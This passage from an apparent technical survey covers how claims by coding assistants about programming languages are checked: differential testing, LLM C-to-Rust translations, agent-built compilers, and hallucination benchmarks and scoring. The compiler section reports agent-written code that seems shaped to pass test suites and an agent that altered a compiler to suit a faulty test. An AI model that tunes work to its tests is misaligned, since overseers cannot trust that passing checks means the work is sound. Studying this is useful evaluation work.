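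A full JavaScript engine is too complex for this method, so Loring and Kinder applied it to polyfills, which are short JavaScript versions of built-in functions that programmers load when an engine lacks them. This produced 96,470 distinct tests. They then measured how many branches these tests and Test262 reached in QuickJS, a small engine. For `Array.from`, Test262 alone reached 75% of the branches, and adding the generated tests raised this to 89%. Across the 15 internal functions they measured, the gain ranged from about 2 to 15 percentage points. For every function, the generated tests alone reached fewer branches than Test262.

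These figures are for selected functions in one engine, and a test can reach a branch without exposing a bug in it. The generated tests found no bugs in the three full engines that Loring and Kinder tried. All 17 bugs were in a single polyfill package, mdn-polyfills.

### Asking several engines

A generated test has no expected result, because nobody has worked out what the standard requires for it. Both teams therefore used differential testing, running the same program in several implementations and comparing the results. In Loring and Kinder's version, if exactly one implementation disagrees with the rest, the software marks it as wrong, and if several disagree, a person decides. One test case checked whether the array `[0, 0]`, treated as a string, includes an empty string. The correct result is true, because every string does, but mdn-polyfills returned false because it never converted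 the array to a string.

The method takes few resources and finds real bugs. Lima and colleagues made small random changes to existing tests, ran the changed tests in five engines and reported 24 bugs, of which developers confirmed 17. They also ran the tests that came with one engine on the others and reported 35 bugs, of which developers confirmed 23. But a person had to inspect the disagreements, because engines can legitimately differ. For example, the standard did not fully specify the order in which a `for-in` loop visits an object's properties, and engine developers used this freedom to make their engines faster.

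A majority vote among JavaScript engines can give the wrong answer about what the language requires. For example, Chrome and Safari would outvote Firefox on the result of sorting with the inconsistent comparison function `(a, b) => (a > b ? 1 : 0)`, although the standard permits both results. Votes are also unreliable just after a change to the standard. TC39 warns that existing engines will usually fail the tests for a new proposal because they haven't implemented it yet, so they could outvote the first engine to implement it correctly.

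The voting implementations may also not be independent. Loring and Kinder used five, but two were polyfill packages that ran inside Node.js, which was itself one of the five, so a mistake in the underlying engine could have affected three votes. No test in their experiment split the vote in a way that needed a person to decide, perhaps because the functions they chose were already mature. They confirmed the 17 bugs by hand.

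### When the standard leaves the answer open

The most careful rules for deciding which disagreements count come from work on translating C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. Anyone who offers such a translation implicitly makes the behaviour claim that the Rust does what the C did. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, checked this claim in November 2026 for eleven translation systems built on language models. Scripts ran the C and the Rust on the same generated inputs and compared every output, with the original C as the oracle.

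A difference counted only if the C code had no undefined behaviour on that input. To check this, Hassnain compiled the code with both GCC and Clang and ran it with sanitizers, which detect memory errors and undefined operations as a program runs. The code also had to give the same results at three optimisation levels, and with characters treated as either signed or unsigned numbers. These checks can still miss undefined behaviour. In one program, the sanitizers did not detect that the C code read stale memory, so Hassnain excluded that case by hand.

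Behaviour that the standard leaves *unspecified* didn't count either. For example, one translation replaced the random-number function `rand()`, but the C standard does not fix which numbers it produces. *Implementation-defined* behaviour did count, because GCC and Clang document their choices and a translation can be expected to match them. Another rule excluded inputs that break a condition in the original program's documentation.

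For example, the Rust version of `uniq`, a utility that removes repeated lines, crashed in the tests. Hassnain rejected this complaint because the C version does arithmetic on a null pointer for every input it reads, which is undefined behavior in C17.

These rules removed 15 of 180 candidate defects, and another five were excluded because the program hung or didn't build, or because Hassnain couldn't confirm a cause. The remaining 160 included at least one from every system. Ninety-three were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and most of the others occurred only on malformed or extreme inputs.

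The exclusions matter more if the inputs are random. One of the eleven systems, VERT, comes with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random inputs. When Hassnain ran it on 36 functions known to be defective, it reported failures in 24, but only six of the failures were real differences on inputs where the C was well-defined. Undefined behaviour is also common in everyday software. Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, logged nearly 11,000 distinct warnings during 59 simple tasks on a Linux desktop.

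The translation systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. In 81 of those cases, the check as released never compared the original program with its translation on an input for which their results differed. VERT's translation of a function for hexagonal numbers is typical. For an input n, the C returns n(2n − 1) and the Rust returns n², so 3 gives 15 in C and 9 in Rust. VERT's records mark the translation as having passed a model checker, a tool that can examine all inputs within a limit. Here the checker was limited to 0 and 1, for which the two formulas agree, and a set-up mistake kept it from reaching the comparison anyway. Another system, SACTOR, accepted a translation whose test printed a failure message, because SACTOR's check read only the exit code, which indicated success even when the test failed.

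Hassnain's tests also miss some defects. Hassnain estimated their recall by planting small bugs in translations, such as a changed operator, and counting how many the tests caught. Recall ranged from 20% for one system to 91% for another, so the 160 defects are probably well short of the true number. A language model sorted and labelled the cases, and an author checked only 12 of the labels blind, though the study confirmed every counted defect in the source code.

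An existing program used as an oracle may have bugs. In 12 of the 160 defects, the Rust translation followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer where the C did not. Hassnain counted these as defects because the question was whether the translation matches the C. In those cases, an assistant's claim that "this behaves exactly like the original" would be false, but the claim that "this function is correct" might be true.

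### Agents that build to a test suite

In 2026 people began to publish whole language implementations that coding agents had written with conformance suites to guide them. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes one from Anthropic, a C compiler that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in two weeks for just under $20,000. It consisted of 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, including GCC's torture tests, and could build the Linux kernel.

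Passing the suites was not enough to ensure that a compiler could build the kernel. Carlini reports that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. With Opus 4.6, the agents got stuck on the kernel because it is one huge program, and every agent kept running into the same bug. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and an agent could narrow it down by moving more of them back to GCC.

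Other people soon tested the compiler with programs that its developers had not chosen. The compiler researcher John Regehr's group maintains Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs. YARPGen predicts what each of its programs should print, while users of Csmith compile each program with two compilers and compare the results. Regehr (2026) cites a first trial in which Anthropic's compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. The compiler had passed 99% of most suites, but it miscompiled about 9% of these programs overall.

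Many of the bugs concerned the size and sign of whole numbers. For example, the compiler could treat `-8u` in a constant expression as minus eight. The `u` makes the number unsigned, so the C standard requires 4,294,967,288 (2³² − 8) if unsigned integers have 32 bits. Regehr says most of the bugs are the kind a person would make by implementing C "without reading the standard closely and carefully".

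How far the tests shaped the compiler is disputed. A review published by Modular found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, and concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond them. Regehr's results are more encouraging. He had another agent, OpenAI's Codex, fix each bug he found, and after 11 fixes neither of his two program generators could trigger a miscompilation in an overnight run of about 200,000 programs. If the design had been hopelessly specialised, 11 fixes would not have been enough. But the run tested only the part of C that the two generators produce. Codex also went badly wrong once, when Regehr accidentally gave it a test program with undefined behaviour and it tried to "fix" the compiler to suit that program.

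Random valid programs can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones, which is where Shape of Code found the biggest weakness. The compiler accepted arithmetic on structures (groups of variables), which C forbids, and repeated declarations of the same name. The post attributes this to models learning mostly from code that compiles, so they see few of the errors a compiler must catch. The choice of tests may also have contributed, since an agent can pass a suite of valid programs without adding these checks. The post also found code for an optimisation that had no visible effect on the compiler's output. Programs give the right results without the optimisation, so a test that checks only results would still pass.

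The port of LibJS, the JavaScript engine in the Ladybird browser, went more smoothly. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate the engine's front end, which turns JavaScript into simpler instructions called bytecode, from C++ into Rust. The translation took about two weeks and produced 25,000 lines. Kling directed the work through hundreds of small prompts, so it is weaker evidence about what agents can do alone. The Rust version showed no regressions on 52,898 Test262 tests and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, and it is now the default on all platforms (Ladybird, 2026).

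"No regressions" means that the new version did no worse than the old one. It doesn't give a pass rate, because a test that both versions failed would not show up. Kling also required both versions to produce identical bytecode, which is stronger evidence. This check can reveal a mistake even when a program's final result is right, and it works on any JavaScript, with or without a test. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side to compare them on ordinary pages. Willison (2026) argues that having a trusted implementation to compare against makes this kind of project much less risky. Carlini's agents had one in GCC, but when they built the kernel they could check only whether the finished product worked. The drawback of Kling's method is that the Rust code has to reproduce the C++ version's bugs, including any departures from the JavaScript standard.

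## How a statement about a language is checked and scored

Kling could check the port of LibJS by running two programs side by side. An assistant's answer is harder to check because it is English prose and may contain several claims. Suppose a programmer has an array of numbers called `prices` and asks how to sort it. The assistant recommends `prices.sort()` and says that the call puts the numbers in ascending order, returns a new array, leaving the original unchanged, keeps equal elements in their original order, and is fast.

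To judge a coding assistant's answer, a checker has to split it into single claims, decide which version of the language each claim is about, write a test, run it and interpret the result.

### From an answer to a verdict

The answer contains four claims. The checker rewrites each one to make sense without the others, replacing "it" with something like "`sort()`, called without a comparison function on an array of numbers". Omitting the qualifier "of numbers" could change the verdict, since the same claim about strings such as `["b", "a"]` would be true. Splitting the answer into claims also affects the reported error rate. If two of the four claims are false, a researcher could report either that 50% of the assistant's claims were false or that 100% of its answers contained a false claim.

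The answer doesn't mention a version, so a reasonable default is the current edition of the JavaScript standard, unless the programmer's project specifies an older platform. The choice doesn't affect three of the claims, but it matters for the order of equal elements, which the standard has guaranteed only since 2019. The checker also has to decide whether a claim is about JavaScript or about one engine, because a run in Node.js is direct evidence only about Node.js.

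Two of the claims need only a few lines of code:

```
const input = [10, 9, 1];
const output = input.sort();

const ascending = output.every((n, i) => i === 0 || output[i - 1] <= n);
const newArray = output !== input;
```

The variable `ascending` is true if no number is smaller than the one before it, and `newArray` is true if `sort()` returned a different array from the one it received. Both are false because `output` is `[1, 10, 9]`, where 9 follows 10, and `output` is the same array as `input`.

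The claim about equal elements needs a different test, because nobody could tell whether two equal numbers had swapped places. The checker can sort records that have the same price but different names, using a function that compares only their prices.

| Claim about `sort()` | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Puts numbers in ascending order | Returns `[1, 10, 9]` for `[10, 9, 1]` | False |
| Returns a new array | Returns the array it received | False |
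| Keeps equal elements in order | The tests pass, and the standard requires it | True |
| Is fast | The answer gives no array size or time limit | Undecided |

A checker may also have to return "undecided" because a test timed out or because it doesn't have the right version of a library. But if the standard leaves a result open, the checker can often still reach a verdict. For example, JavaScript doesn't guarantee one particular order when sorting with an inconsistent comparison function, so a claim that it does is false.

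### Counterexamples and passing tests

A single run was enough to refute the claim about ascending order because the claim covers every array of numbers. `sort()` puts `[10, 9, 1]` in the wrong order, so the claim is false no matter how many other arrays `sort()` orders correctly.

Passing tests don't prove that a statement about a language is true. Suppose a tester checks whether `sort()` puts numbers in numerical order, using random pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. `sort()` gets a pair wrong only if one number has a single digit and that digit is larger than the first digit of the other number, as with 9 and 10. This happens in 7.2% of pairs, so 50 random tests would miss the error only about 2.4% of the time. But if the tester uses only two-digit prices, no number of tests will find the error, because numbers with the same number of digits come out in the same order whether `sort()`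 compares them as numbers or as strings.

More tests therefore help only if the inputs include the kind that fails. Testing can prove a claim only when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. `String.fromCodePoint` accepts 1,114,112 numbers, and a program can try every one, which would prove a claim about its results in one version of one engine. Arrays of any length have no such limit, so to prove a general claim about them, someone has to reason from the rules of the language, as with the standard's steps for `CompareArrayElements`.

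One example is enough to prove a claim that something *can* happen, such as "`sort()` can put numbers in the wrong order", but no number of correctly sorted arrays would refute it. In contrast, a single counterexample refutes a claim that something always happens, so a checker must take the kind of claim into account when interpreting a result.

Several of the studies described above automated parts of this process. Wang and colleagues' system extracts claims from prose, but relies on a second model to judge them. Mohammed and colleagues wrote their checking scripts by hand. Hassnain automated running and comparing programs, but only to check one fixed claim, that a translation matches its original. None of the three automates the whole process, from arbitrary prose to an executed test. Writing the test is probably the hard part, because whoever writes it has to understand exactly what the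 English claim means.

### How well models write formal properties

To try to prove a claim for all inputs, instead of testing it, a checker needs the claim written as a formal property. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, measured how well language models write such properties. Their benchmark, FormalBench, contains 700 short Java programs that the researchers had checked by hand. The model has to describe each program's behaviour in JML, a language for stating properties of Java code. OpenJML, a verification tool, then tries to prove that the program has those properties.

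One of their examples, with shorter names, is a method that adds 2 to a number `n`, `t` times:

```
//@ requires n >= 0 && t >= 0 && n + 2*t <= Integer.MAX_VALUE;
//@ ensures \result == n + 2*t;
int addTwos(int n, int t) {
  int r = n;
  //@ maintaining r == n + 2*(i-1) && 1 <= i && i <= t+1;
  for (int i = 1; i <= t; i++) r = r + 2;
  return r;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the claim that the method returns n + 2t. The `maintaining` line is a loop invariant, a statement that must be true before every pass through the loop. Before the first pass, `i` is 1 and `r` equals `n`, so the invariant holds. Each pass adds 2 to `r` and 1 to `i`, so if the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards. The loop ends when `i` reaches t + 1, when the invariant gives r = n + 2t. This argument covers every permitted `n` and `t`, which no set of test runs could practically do.

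The `requires` line contains conditions that an English description would probably omit. The maximum value of Java's `int` type is 2,147,483,647, and a sum above that wraps round to a negative number. With `n` at the maximum and `t` equal to 1, the method returns −2,147,483,647. The statement "This method returns n plus twice t" is therefore false if it covers every possible input, though most programmers would call it true. Before the statement can be checked, someone has to decide whether it covers every possible input.

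Le-Cong and colleagues found that with a plain prompt, even the better models wrote properties that OpenJML could verify for only about 10% of programs. DeepSeek-V3 had the best result, 16.6%, with a prompt that had it work through easier subproblems first. OpenJML rejected 56.8% of that model's attempts and returned "unknown" for the remaining 26.6%. In most of the unknown cases, the properties lacked a detail that the proof needed. For programs with loops, which usually need an invariant, fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded.

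Many answers failed because of their form. Some of the open models often answered in plain English instead of JML, and up to 77% of their responses were invalid. Changes that don't affect what a program does, such as renaming its variables or replacing a `switch` statement with `if` statements, turned between 27.2% and 39.2% of successes into failures, depending on the model. Prompts that explained the specific error raised the number of verifiable answers by about 25%, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

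A verified property can still be too weak to be useful. "The result is at least `n`" is true of the method above, but it would also be true of a faulty version that added 3 each time. Le-Cong and colleagues measured this by introducing faults into each program and counting how many of the faulty versions violated the model's properties. The models seldom wrote provable properties, but those they wrote were usually thorough. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini produced verifiable properties for only 10.6% of programs, and these caught 97.2% of the faults.

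The newest of these models date from early 2025, and current ones probably score much higher. Checking an assistant's claim is also easier in one respect, because the claim already gives the property and the model only has to translate it. But the benchmark shows that the translated property can be weaker or stronger than the claim. A weaker formal property can lead the checker to accept a false claim, while a stronger one, for example one that omits the limit on the size of the result, can lead it to reject a true claim.

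### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Researchers usually want to know how often an assistant makes false claims, and a checker that makes mistakes gives them the wrong rate. They can correct the rate if they know how often the checker makes each kind of mistake. The checker's *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of false claims that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of true claims that it does not flag.

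The flagged claims are a mixture of false claims that the checker caught and true claims that it flagged by mistake:

```
flagged rate = actual rate × sensitivity
               + (1 − actual rate) × (1 − specificity)
```

Here the actual rate is the share of all claims that are really false. Rearranging the equation gives:

```
actual rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)
              / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
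```

Suppose a checker flags 8% of an assistant's claims as false, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The actual rate of false claims is then (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.06 / 0.68, which is about 8.8%. Out of 10,000 claims, about 882 are false, and the checker catches 618 of them. It also flags 182 of the 9,118 true claims, for a total of 800 flags. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so the correction is small even though the checker misses 30% of the false claims.

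A small change in specificity changes the result a lot. With the same 8% of claims flagged, a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.98 implies an actual rate of only 4.6%. At 0.92 the implied rate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. When most claims are true, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, so measuring the checker's specificity well is especially important for a fairly accurate assistant.

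The correction also increases random error, because dividing by 0.68 multiplies the uncertainty in the flagged rate by about 1.5, before counting any uncertainty about the sensitivity and specificity. If a checker's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, it flags true and false claims equally often, so it gives no information, and the formula divides by zero.

To estimate the two figures, researchers can label a sample of claims by hand or plant false ones and see how many the checker finds. They may need to do this separately for each assistant they compare. The recall of Hassnain's tests, for example, ranged from 20% to 91% depending on the translation system. If a checker with no false alarms flagged 8% of claims from each of two assistants, but its recall was 20% for one and 91% for the other, their actual rates of false claims would be 40% and 8.8%.

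The formula does not account for undecided claims. If a checker finds 8 claims in 100 false, 72 true and 20 undecided, and makes no mistakes, the actual rate of false claims is between 8% and 28%. Leaving out the undecided claims would give 10%, but this assumes that undecided claims are false as often as decided ones. They may well be false more often, if claims about obscure features are harder to check.

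### Questions with reference answers

Most benchmarks of programming knowledge consist of short questions, each with a reference answer taken from a document. Another language model checks whether the reply matches the reference answer, which avoids the work of writing tests.

CodeSimpleQA, from December 2025, scores answers by comparing them with reference answers. Yang and colleagues based its roughly 1,500 questions, about half in English and half in Chinese, on sources such as code documentation and Stack Overflow. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference. An answer that does neither, such as a vague reply, counts as not attempted.

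GPT-5's overall score of 67.2 averages very different results, including 88.4 on operating systems, 58.1 on programming languages and 47.5 on web technologies. OpenAI's older o3 scored 59.1 on programming languages, one point more than GPT-5, but with about 250 questions in that category, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also found that giving a model documents to read helps most when the documentation changes often.

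AA-Omniscience covers a wider range of subjects and has more recent results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in six domains, including software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised the ambiguous ones and discarded those that were too easy for models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models had to answer without tools or documents. They were told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

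Because the agent removed easy questions, the error rates are useful for comparing models on difficult facts, but they don't measure how often a model makes false claims in ordinary use.

The published examples differ in how easily a machine could check the answer. One question asks which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses `delete` on `super.prop`. Running the code in a JavaScript engine quickly gives the answer, `ReferenceError`. Another asks which version of the Python library NumPy first allowed an empty list for a certain argument. A machine could check this by installing successive versions and trying each one, though reading the release notes would be quicker.

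Some of the Java questions are harder to turn into a program. In *ArtificialAnalysis benchmarks*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum, one user reported that 5 of 10 public Java questions asked how many of something exist in a particular version. One asked in how many distinct contexts Java SE 22 allows a lambda expression (a short function without a name). The answer depends on how the specification divides the contexts. The user doubted that even a human developer could answer without checking the documentation.

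Matching a reply to a reference answer also creates errors that running code would not. The reference answer to the NumPy question is "1.5.0", and Jackson and colleagues instruct the grading model to mark "1.5" as incorrect. The question did ask for a three-part version number, but many programmers would accept the shorter form, so counting it as a hallucination would be misleading.

Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. The correction for an imperfect checker applies to graders too. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers, the error rate of a model that got 80% of the questions right would appear 1.6 percentage points too high. Wrong rejections like these could make up a substantial part of a strong model's measured error, though they would matter little for a weak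 model.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Jackson and colleagues report three measures. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 20.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, here 50%.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right. Here that is 30 out of 50, or 60%.
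- **The index** adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and divides by the number of questions. Here it is 20 on a scale from −100 to 100.

Partly correct answers add nothing to the index, but they count as "not right" in the hallucination rate.

The 60% is the hallucination rate, which measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The share of its answers that are false is 37.5%, because 30 of its 80 answers were wrong. A model can have a lower hallucination rate than another and still be far less reliable, as an extreme example from a user on the Julia forum shows. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, while one with 10 right answers, 81 wrong ones and 9 refusals has a rate of 90%.

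The index avoids this problem, and its ranking of the models at launch was very different from the ranking by accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both answering 39% of the questions correctly. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Grok 4's index was therefore close to zero and GPT-5's was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but it declined to answer more often and had the highest index, 4.8. It also led in software engineering. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and still had a better index than GPT-5.

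Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-6 Astra reached 44 on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original questions. The company has since replaced those questions with version 1.1, which has 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The new version omits the questions that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The index is now called the Net Score.

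Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, and the remaining 9% were partly correct or declined. Although it is the most accurate model on the list, about 57% of the responses it did not get fully correct were therefore wrong, which is its hallucination rate.

The most recent scores by programming language that users have quoted come from the original version. In the Julia forum discussion, Claude Fable 5 had an index of 89 for Python and 88 for Julia, while no model scored above 48 for Java. An index of 89 means that at most 5.5% of the answers were wrong. An earlier, undated article by Dudov gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 56 in Python and 50 in JavaScript, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 56. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the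 best Python score rose by more than 30 points within about a year.

Lower scores on Java don't necessarily mean that models know it much less well than Python, because the questions differ between languages. Counting items in the Java specification may be harder than recalling the name of a Python option. Some of the improvement could be due to training on the 600 public questions, as one forum user suggested. Another thought that the ranking of models was probably about right but that the benchmark exaggerated the gaps between them.

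### When guessing pays

A scoring rule also gives companies an incentive to train their models to guess or to abstain. On the index, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. This is higher than the score for abstaining only if *q* is above 50%.

A model that is 60% confident, for example, should answer. Over 100 such questions, the expected result is 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, for an index of 20, whereas declining them all would give 0. An assistant that answered them all would be following the scoring rule, but 40% of its answers would be false.

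If a wrong answer loses *p* points instead of 1, answering raises the expected score only when *q*, the chance of being right, is above p / (1 + p). With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score, which is Kalai and colleagues' criticism of ordinary benchmarks. A penalty of 9 points raises the threshold to 90%.

Jackson and colleagues are more concerned that the penalty may be too harsh. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models at launch. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold for answering to about 33%.

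The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm it would do, so a single penalty can't suit all software questions. If an agent suggests a function that doesn't exist and the compiler rejects it seconds later, the mistake does little harm, and a guess at 33% confidence may be worth trying. If an assistant tells a programmer that a database query is safe from injection, a wrong answer could do far more harm than "I don't know", so the confidence required to answer should be well above 50%.

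Combining the measures can produce odd incentives. Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index of model ability, in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinated responses (1 minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's results now correctly answers one more question in every 100, which it used to decline. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate also rises, from about 57% to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by a smaller number of questions it didn't get right. This subtracts 0.14 points, so the extra correct answer slightly lowers the model's overall score. The effect is tiny, but it's a reason to look at the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately.

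### Could a model's own confidence replace a checker?

Programmers might not need a separate checker if models could predict when they were likely to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Abstention is a rough test of calibration, because a model that can predict its own errors should decline the questions it would get wrong.

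The evidence for this idea has improved. In 2025 GPT-5 gave wrong answers to most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, even though the prompt told it not to guess. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has a hallucination rate of 4%. A model with that rate and an accuracy of 70% would give wrong answers to 1.2% of all questions. However, a model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original leaderboard, 1%, presumably because it declined most questions.

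Good calibration still doesn't identify which claims are false. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant makes 1,000 claims, 900 with 99% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence. We would expect 9 false claims in the first group and 40 in the second. A programmer who checked only the 100 uncertain claims would find most of the errors with a tenth of the work. But the other 9 would have the same confidence as 891 true claims, so the programmer could find them only by checking that group too.

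Measuring calibration also requires someone to check a sample of the model's claims, for example to find out that 99% of its most confident ones are true. The result may not carry over to another library or programming language. The AA-Omniscience questions are short and isolated, and the prompt invites the model to abstain. But an assistant that writes `prices.sort()` in the middle of a long program makes an implicit claim about JavaScript without stating any confidence in it. Token probabilities are a poor substitute for stated confidence because they also depend on wording. If a true statement can be worded in many ways, the model may give each wording a low probability.

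The main weakness of a model's confidence as a check is that it comes from the same training as the claim. If a model has learned that `sort()` orders numbers by size, it is also likely to be confident about it. Running `[10, 9, 1].sort()` gives evidence that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Confidence is therefore more useful for deciding what to check first. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that models that know relatively little but seldom guess could pass the questions they can't answer to external tools.

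## Whether models follow formal rules when they predict what a program does

A coding assistant that states what `[10, 9, 1].sort()` returns without running it is making a prediction. Researchers can test thousands of such predictions with little effort, because running the program gives the right answer and nobody has to interpret an English sentence first.

### Predicting outputs in ordinary languages

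CRUXEval (2024) is the standard test of this kind. It contains 800 machine-generated Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. In one task, a model must give a function's exact output for a given input. In the other, it must find an input that produces a given output.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found that the best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both predicted about 99% of the original outputs correctly. They then made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions by slightly changing the original input. On these inputs, Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80%. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% when the researchers kept the original inputs and renamed the variables, or rewrote the code in equivalent ways, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

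GPT-5.2 may have seen some of the original answers in training, since CRUXEval had been public for well over a year. Spiess and colleagues also used each company's default settings, which may have contributed to the drop, because a model that does little reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering) has to rely more on memory. The smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 97% on both the old and the new inputs, so not all OpenAI models show the drop.

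Spiess and colleagues are particularly concerned that GPT-5.2 got all ten new inputs right for only 56% of the functions. But if its errors had been scattered at random, that figure would have been about 10%, so the errors must be concentrated in some functions while GPT-5.2 handles others reliably.

All three models were much worse at predicting crashes. When a new input made a function fail, GPT-5 Nano named the right error 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 15%. The prompt asked them to complete a statement about what the function returns, which may have encouraged them to make up a value. Programmers also ask leading questions like this, and an assistant that gives a plausible return value for a call that crashes has made a false claim about the program's behaviour.

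Scores also fall on more complex programs. In *The Path Not Taken* (2026), Grok-4 Reasoning scored 85.6% when reasoning forward from an input through CRUXEval's functions, but 55.3% on the harder programs in PythonSaga.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a harder test from October 2026, with 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. The models couldn't run any code. For each case, the model predicts the program's output for a short run and a longer one, and the values of certain variables during a loop and just after it. One program loops once for each character in a string of zeros and ones. It prints 9 for `00110` and 251,502 for a particular string of 1,002 characters.

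| Model and setting | Short run | Longer run | Variables during loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning raised a model's overall score by 33 to 55 percentage points. A model's quick answer about what code does may therefore be far less reliable than its answer after working through the steps.

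It is less clear why accuracy drops on longer runs. A longer run can take different branches and produce larger numbers, so length itself may not be the cause. Spiess and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the number of decisions in a run increased. In the October data, however, the total amount of data a program handled over a run did not predict errors once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

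A correct output doesn't prove that the model followed the program's steps. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models and found that they sometimes gave the right output but the wrong intermediate values. A model might, for example, recognise that a function sorts a list and then sort the list in its own way, which can give the wrong output if the function contains an unusual detail.

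### A small language whose rules can change

In these tests, a model usually reaches the same answer whether it relies on patterns from its training or applies the rules of the language. A model that has seen millions of Python programs can predict that `2 + 3` gives 5 without consulting a definition of `+`. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that distinguishes the two methods by supplying the rules and then changing them.

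The programs are in C\*, a tiny C-like language with integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if` and `while`. The model receives a program, one solved example and a complete definition of the language, written as either 78 small-step rules or 36 coarser K rules.

There are three sets of programs. People adapted 162 programs, with a median of 19 lines, from solutions to coding exercises. They replaced meaningful variable names with random strings so that the names wouldn't reveal a program's purpose. A language model translated another 165, with a median of 106 lines, from contest solutions. A random generator wrote the remaining 165, which have a median of 794 lines and contain deeply nested loops and pointless arithmetic.

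The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on three tasks: predicting the final value of every variable, listing the rules needed to execute a single statement, and writing out the whole run with the rule applied and the variables' values at each step.

They also made two altered versions of the language. One swaps the meanings of familiar symbols: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". The other replaces the operators and keywords with characters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script. A model that follows the supplied rules should cope with both versions, but one that relies on habit should do worse with the swapped symbols. Their usual meanings are now wrong, whereas the ancient characters have no usual meaning in code.

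### A swapped program by hand

One of the human-written programs adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8. Slightly shortened, and without its declarations, it is:

```
i = 3;
r = 8;
while (i <= r) {
  if ((i % 2) == 0) { sum = sum + i; } else { }
  i = i + 1;
}
```

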